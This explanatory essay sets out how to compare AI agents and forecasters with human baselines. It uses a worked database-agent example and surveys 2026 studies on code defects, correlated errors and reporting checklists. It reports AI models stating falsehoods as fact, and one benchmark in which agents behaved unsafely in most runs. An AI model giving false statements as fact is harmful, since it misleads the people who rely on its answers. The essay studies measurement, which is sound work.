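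In mid-2026 the institute reported new results in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disagreed in *Not So Fast*. It argued that an AI anchored to market prices has to change its forecast when the market overreacts, whereas superforecasters can keep theirs. This could be a weakness on some questions. But Good Judgment also relied on Metaculus's reports that Metaculus's professional forecasters led "by a large margin" in every quarterly contest, which was no longer true in either 2026 round.

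The evidence therefore suggests that AI forecasts about as well as the best people on short-term questions. Neither contest has yet shown that AI forecasts better than they do.

### "People make mistakes too"

When an AI system makes something up, its defenders often reply that people make mistakes too. In May 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told reporters that AI models probably hallucinate (state something false as if it were a fact) less than people do, though in more surprising ways, and that the answer depends on how you measure it.

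Like the 94 percent argument for self-driving cars, the common reply points to human errors without giving an error rate for people or machines. Amodei's version is at least a testable claim about performance. He presented it as a suspicion, and he was right that the answer depends on the measure. Suppose a person and a model answer the same 100 questions, and both may say "I don't know".

| | Person | Model |
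|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 80 |
| Wrong | 10 | 15 |
| "I don't know" | 50 | 5 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 10% | 15% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 20% | 16% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 17% | 75% |

This model hallucinates in a smaller share of the answers it gives than the person does, but on a larger share of all the questions asked. When it can't get the answer right, it states something false three times in four, compared with one time in six for the person. But it also gets twice as many questions right, so plenty of users would sensibly prefer it.

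A good test of Amodei's claim would give people and the AI the same sources and let both say when they don't know. The people would need enough time and pay to work carefully. Graders who don't know who wrote what would check each factual statement and record how serious each falsehood was and how easily a reader could have spotted it. That last measure matters because of Amodei's point about surprising errors. An accountant checking a colleague's report knows to look for swapped digits and out-of-date figures, but she is less likely to check whether a cited court ruling exists, because colleagues seldom invent one.

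None of the four comparisons measured hallucination. In Microsoft's, the doctors were wrong in about 80 percent of cases and the AI in about 20 percent, but those errors can include forced guesses, which are not hallucinations. Nobody in that test could decline to answer, so a doctor who would have sent the patient to a specialist had to name a disease anyway.

Forecasters on Metaculus can express doubt by answering 50 percent, and they lose a lot of points for a confident mistake. The bots' scores suggest that AI systems built for forecasting can judge their own uncertainty roughly as well as professionals can. This mildly supports Amodei. But predicting events is a different task from stating facts. The winning bot in the spring round also ran several kinds of news search and combined repeated forecasts before answering, which is more than most people do when they ask a chatbot a question.

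Even if Amodei is right about the rate of false statements, their number could still rise. Suppose a firm's staff write 1,000 reports a year and 4 percent, or 40, contain a false statement. An AI system halves the rate to 2 percent but makes reports so cheap that the firm produces 10,000 a year, which leaves it with 200 bad reports to find.

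## What would a fair comparison between an AI agent and people require?

A company that already uses both staff and an AI agent can compare them on its own work instead of relying on test scores. Suppose a retailer called Larkfield lets both make changes to its databases, such as adding a field for phone numbers or moving old orders to another server. Over six months, staff make 20,000 changes, the agent makes 10,000, and 90 outages follow. According to the incident reports, human error caused 81 of the outages, AI error caused six and faulty hardware caused three.

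A manager says that 90 percent of outages are human error and proposes giving all the changes to the agent. But staff made two-thirds of the changes, so they were likely to make most of the errors too. It is better to start by dividing each side's outages by the number of changes it made. This gives 4.05 outages per 1,000 changes for staff and 0.6 for the agent, which makes the agent appear 85 percent safer. That figure still needs several corrections, some of which favour the agent and some the staff.

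### Define the task and the harm

Larkfield should write down what the task is and what counts as harm before anyone looks at the results, so that no one can pick the definition that suits their side. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (Choong, Greene and colleagues, 2026) offers a worksheet for this, in which people who know the work name the use, the users, the intended outcomes, the likely good and bad effects, and the measures.

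Larkfield counted only outages, probably because customers complain about them. But a bad change can also delete records or show them to the wrong people while the system seems to run normally. Including those incidents adds 26 to the count, 19 attributed to staff in the reports and seven to the agent, which reduces the agent's lead to 74 percent.

A fair comparison also has to measure harm in the same kind of setting for the agent and for people. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which 66 percent of 6,560 agent runs finished the task but also met a preset definition of unsafe behaviour, and warns that this is not an incident rate for real use. Comparing that figure with staff incidents on live databases would be very unfair to the agent.

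### Count first and assign fault later

The next step is to count incidents by who made the change, regardless of who was at fault. Of the 100 incidents now attributed to staff in the reports, 22 began with a change the agent wrote. An engineer had approved the change or had given the agent broader permissions than it needed, and this was recorded as human error. Two of the three hardware failures happened during staff changes and one during an agent change. The new count is 80 incidents for staff and 36 for the agent, which cuts the agent's lead to 10 percent.

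Larkfield should count the failures of the agent's supervisors and designers against the agent, because it can't have the agent without those people. If approving 200 changes a day makes an engineer careless, that carelessness is a drawback of using the agent. Larkfield should likewise count reviewers' mistakes against the staff whose work they review. The agent also gets credit for every error its supervisor catches, so the result applies only to an agent with that much supervision.

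*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) supports evaluating the whole system, not the agent alone. It examines 8,356 scenarios of what could go wrong with agents at work and finds that the risks often come from breakdowns between the worker and the agent. Because these scenarios aren't recorded incidents, they suggest where to look for breakdowns but not how often they happen.

### Look equally hard for both sides' mistakes

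Larkfield logs every command the agent runs, and a program checks each of the agent's changes for damaged data. Staff mistakes enter the records only if somebody reports them. An engineer who deletes 40 rows by accident and restores them before lunch may never mention it. When Larkfield runs the same program on the staff's changes, it finds 40 more incidents, which brings the staff total to 120 and increases the agent's lead to 40 percent.

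Software researchers also have trouble finding a human error rate to compare with an AI's. *Between the Commits* (2026) used logs from a program written entirely by AI, in which 15 of 105 attempts at generating code failed in some way. The paper had no comparable figure for human developers, because they fix many of their own mistakes before saving a version that anyone else can see.

Unequal checking can also hide agents' mistakes. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared reviews of changes made by agents and by people in the same software projects. Among the reviewed changes, people working without AI reviewed 25 percent of those made by people but only 8 percent of those made by agents. If human reviewers notice problems that AI reviewers miss, more of the agents' mistakes will go unrecorded.

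### Match the work and the tools

Larkfield gave the agent mostly easy work.

| Type of change | Staff changes | Staff incidents | Per 1,000 | Agent changes | Agent incidents | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 12,000 | 24 | 2 | 9,000 | 9 | 1 |
| Difficult | 8,000 | 96 | 12 | 1,000 | 27 | 27 |

The manager wants the agent to do everything, so the comparison should cover Larkfield's whole workload, which is 70 percent routine. On that mix, staff would have 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 12 = 5.0 incidents per 1,000 changes. The agent would have 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 27 = 8.8, or 76 percent more.

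But staff rehearse every difficult change on a copy of the database, and the agent was allowed to use the copy for only 600 of its 1,000 difficult changes. It had nine incidents in those 600 changes and 18 in the other 400. With the copy, the agent's rate on difficult changes is 15 incidents per 1,000 and its overall rate is 5.2, almost the same as the staff's. If Larkfield intends to run the agent without the copy, it should base the comparison on the other 400 changes, which raises the agent's overall rate to 14.2.

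Limited permissions can also make an agent look better than it is. An agent that isn't allowed to delete anything can't delete the wrong thing, but someone on the staff still has to do the deleting.

The mix of work matters just as much in real data. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) looked for changes to Python programs that could break other software relying on them. It found such a change in 3.45 percent of the files that agents edited and 7.40 percent of those that people edited, but the result depends on the type of work.

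| Type of work | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance improvements | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Restructuring code | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores, such as routine upkeep | 9.35% | 4.95% |

If both groups did equal amounts of all five, the agents' average would be 5.2 percent and the people's 4.7, so the agents would go from doing much better than people to doing slightly worse. An equal mix is arbitrary, as is the mix in the data. Some breaking changes are deliberate, so this outcome is only a rough measure of harm.

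### Name the baseline and the decision

Trainees made 2,000 of the staff's 12,000 routine changes but caused half of the 24 resulting incidents. Trainees caused 6 incidents per 1,000 changes, qualified engineers 1.2, and the agent 1. The agent is therefore much safer than the trainees on routine changes and about as safe as the engineers.

As with drivers, the baseline is the whole staff when deciding whether to replace everyone, and the qualified engineers when judging the agent's competence. Larkfield could also give the agent only the trainees' work. That looks like the safest choice this year, but Larkfield would then need another way to train engineers.

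| After this correction | Staff incidents per 1,000 | Agent incidents per 1,000 | Agent compared with staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outages, with causes as reported | 4.05 | 0.6 | −85% |
| Damaged and exposed data included | 5.0 | 1.3 | −74% |
| Incidents counted by who made the change | 4.0 | 3.6 | −10% |
| Same checks on both | 6.0 | 3.6 | −40% |
| Same mix of work | 5.0 | 8.8 | +76% |
| Same tools | 5.0 | 5.2 | +4% |
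| Qualified staff only | 4.4 | 5.2 | +17% |

### Report severity and uncertainty

The agent did best on routine changes, where it had half as many incidents per change as the staff. Eight of its nine routine incidents took an hour each to repair, but the ninth took 40 hours. The staff's 24 routine incidents took an average of an hour and a half each. Per 1,000 changes, the agent's incidents therefore took 5.3 hours to repair and the staff's took 3.0.

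One incident accounts for that whole reversal. It could be bad luck or a kind of failure that agents have and people don't. Larkfield should report the number of incidents, the total repair time and the worst case separately, because a single average would hide that these measures conflict.

Nine incidents is also a small number. By a standard approximation, the 95 percent confidence interval for the agent's incident rate on routine changes runs from 77 percent below the staff's rate to 8 percent above it. For difficult changes with the rehearsal copy, the interval runs from 37 percent below the staff's rate to about two and a half times that rate. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the approximation is only valid if one incident doesn't make another more likely.

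### When copies make the same mistake

Copies of an agent run on the same model, so they can all start making the same mistake on the same day, like the cars in a robotaxi fleet. If the agent misreads a date format, that one error could cause 20 incidents.

Statisticians allow for this with the *effective sample size*, the number of independent tasks that would give as much information as the tasks actually done:

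effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of tasks, m is the number in each cluster of similar tasks, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a cluster. The tasks are independent if ρ is 0, and all the tasks in a cluster succeed or fail together if it is 1.

Suppose the agent works in batches of 20 similar changes and ρ is 0.1. If one routine change in a batch goes wrong, each of the others then has about a 10 percent chance of going wrong, instead of 0.1 percent. The agent's 9,000 routine changes therefore give as much information as 9,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.1), or about 3,100, independent ones. If ρ were 1, they would give only as much information as 450 independent changes, one for each batch.

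The agent's measured rate stays the same, but the interval widens, running from 85 percent below the staff's rate to 63 percent above it. If the agent's true rate is half the staff's, Larkfield would need about 12,000 routine agent changes to show a difference with independent incidents, and about 35,000 with this much clustering. Correlated failures also affect how much harm is done, because a team that can repair two databases in an afternoon may not be able to repair 20.

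Researchers have found that AI models answering the same questions make highly correlated errors. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the correlation between the errors of two copies of one model was 0.679. By the formula, ten copies are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.679), or 1.4, independent forecasters. Using different models reduced the correlation to 0.396, which makes ten models equivalent to only 2.2. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports even higher correlations for rough numerical estimates, about 0.91 within a model and 0.59 between models on one set of questions. Larkfield shouldn't use these numbers in its own calculation, because its batches contain different changes rather than repeated attempts at the same one.

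Buying agents from several companies may therefore help less than it seems to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among models from the same company and among larger models. But models from different companies share weaknesses too. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), all five agents tested copied security flaws from the code they were extending. When asked to review their work, they spotted the flaws about 70 percent of the time, so an inability to recognize the flaws doesn't fully explain the copying.

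It is hard to measure how much of this correlation comes from the models. If every model fails a question, they may share a flaw, or the question may be hard for anyone. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the answer depends on what researchers assume about difficulty and on which models they include. Giving people the same questions would help separate the two explanations.

Supervision is also less effective when the supervisor and the AI tend to make the same mistakes. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) describes a person who misses 20 percent of hazards working with an AI that misses 30 percent. If their misses are independent, only 6 percent of hazards get past both. If a second AI with the same 20 percent miss rate replaced the person, and the correlation between the two AIs' misses were 0.4, about 13 percent would get past both.

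### What the studies so far have measured

Few published studies compare agents and people on the same safety outcome. Most of the 2026 studies that make this comparison cover software, where records often show who wrote a change. These software studies measure bugs, repairs and security weaknesses, but hardly ever outages or losses.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026), one of the better-matched comparisons, followed changes that open-source projects had accepted. Within 30 days, 3.7 percent of the agents' changes needed a verified fix, compared with 2.3 percent of the people's. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes, with a 95 percent interval of 1.10 to 2.39. The changes date from the first half of 2025, so the agents are well out of date. The comparison also doesn't adjust for how difficult each change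 was. Agents made 70 percent of the fixes to agents' changes, so part of the difference could be that agents return to their own work more readily.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) checked for that kind of problem at one large company. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix within a week of merging an AI-written change than after merging other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, which a bug in the earlier change shouldn't cause. They were probably busier. The study couldn't establish whether a fix concerned the same files, so this is only suggestive, but it shows how a count of later fixes can mislead.

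Agents often look better than people when the outcome measured is a *revert*, the undoing of a change. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) found that developers reverted AI-written code about 0.9 times as often as human code, although the AI code failed to build about 1.3 times as often. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found 32 percent fewer reverts for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, than for people. But in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026), agents' code needed bug fixes at 1.5 times the human rate, and the difference in reverts could have been due to chance. Agents may make more small mistakes and fewer disastrous ones, or reviewers may catch the disastrous ones before a revert is needed.

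Security results also vary by agent and by how people use it. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found passwords or other credentials written into the code in 0.9 percent of agents' changes and 2.2 percent of people's. But the rate was 3.3 percent for Claude Code and 0.5 percent for OpenAI's Codex, so the average for agents is little help in judging the one a company plans to buy. In *SWE-chat* (2026), code that people left to the agent introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for code they wrote with the agent and 0.12 for code they wrote alone.

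There is little evidence on Larkfield's question of whether changes cause failures in live systems. According to *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026), only one published quasi-experiment on AI has covered all four standard measures of software delivery, which include the share of changes that fail. That share fell from 14.3 to 8.7 percent, but the study covered only 42 changes by one team, so the improvement amounts to one or two failures.

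### Two existing checklists

For automated vehicles, *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) makes 15 recommendations about the quality, transparency and interpretation of crash comparisons. Researchers from Waymo, Cruise, insurers and universities wrote it. It requires studies to address differences in reporting, use the same units for both sides, account for the main sources of uncertainty, and say whether a human operator was present. When some bias is likely to remain, Scanlon and colleagues recommend testing how much it matters or choosing the assumption that makes the machine look less safe. They also warn that a percentage reduction in minor crashes doesn't imply the same reduction in serious ones.

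Most of the checklist would suit AI agents with little change. One weakness is that it only recommends, rather than requires, adjusting for differences in exposure, such as the kind of road. At Larkfield, the equivalent adjustment turned a 40 percent advantage into a 76 percent disadvantage.

In a follow-up, *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, all from Waymo, ask researchers to publish their human baselines before the machine has driven many miles, and to fix the reporting period before they analyse anything. More comparisons become possible as data accumulate, and a company could wait until one of them looks good. They also report that work on an international standard has begun.

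STREAM, the reporting standard for chemistry and biology tests, is more useful when researchers recruit people for a test. A report gets one point for each of the 28 criteria it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. For a human baseline, *STREAM (ChemBio)* covers the participants' time limit and motivation as well as the details mentioned earlier. It also covers whether developers say what evidence would have changed their conclusions. But the score reflects only the quality of the reporting, so a full description of a bad test could still score well.

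A missing human baseline can hide how capable a model is. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out before STREAM, gave no human scores. The paper added human scores from other sources and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one of the six.

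### When a human baseline is expensive or impossible

Measuring people costs money, but often less than it seems. Larkfield could have checked a random 5,000 of its 20,000 staff changes for unreported damage, rather than all of them. It could have expected to find about ten of the 40 hidden incidents, and multiplied the number found by four to estimate the total. With ten found, the 95 percent interval for the hidden total is about 19 to 74, which puts the staff's rate between 5.0 and 7.7 per 1,000. That range is imprecise, but even its low end is well above the 4.0 in the original records.

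Recruiting experts for a test is more expensive. An invented example in *STREAM (ChemBio)* has 15 experts working for up to eight hours at $200 an hour, or as much as $24,000 before bonuses. A leading AI company can pay that, but a small firm may not be able to. The firm can still use an agent without a human baseline if it limits what the agent can damage, but it can't claim that the agent is safer than its staff.

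The other objection, that some agents do work no person could do, is harder to answer. Nobody can check a million payments an hour, for example. In such cases *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers for another reference point, such as a threshold set by a panel of experts. Developers may also compare a weaker model with a leading one, but STREAM warns that a dangerous level of ability could come to look normal if the leading models keep getting more capable.

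Another option is to compare the agent with doing nothing. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested AI models on medical cases and found potentially severe errors in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the model. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37 percent. Every model did better than doing nothing, but that is a very low standard for medical advice.

A company could also give people a small sample of the agent's work, such as 2,000 payments to check, and compare their accuracy with the agent's on the same payments. This comparison doesn't measure how likely the agent is to block 50,000 genuine payments in a few minutes, which no member of staff could do by hand, so the company needs to set a separate limit for that risk.
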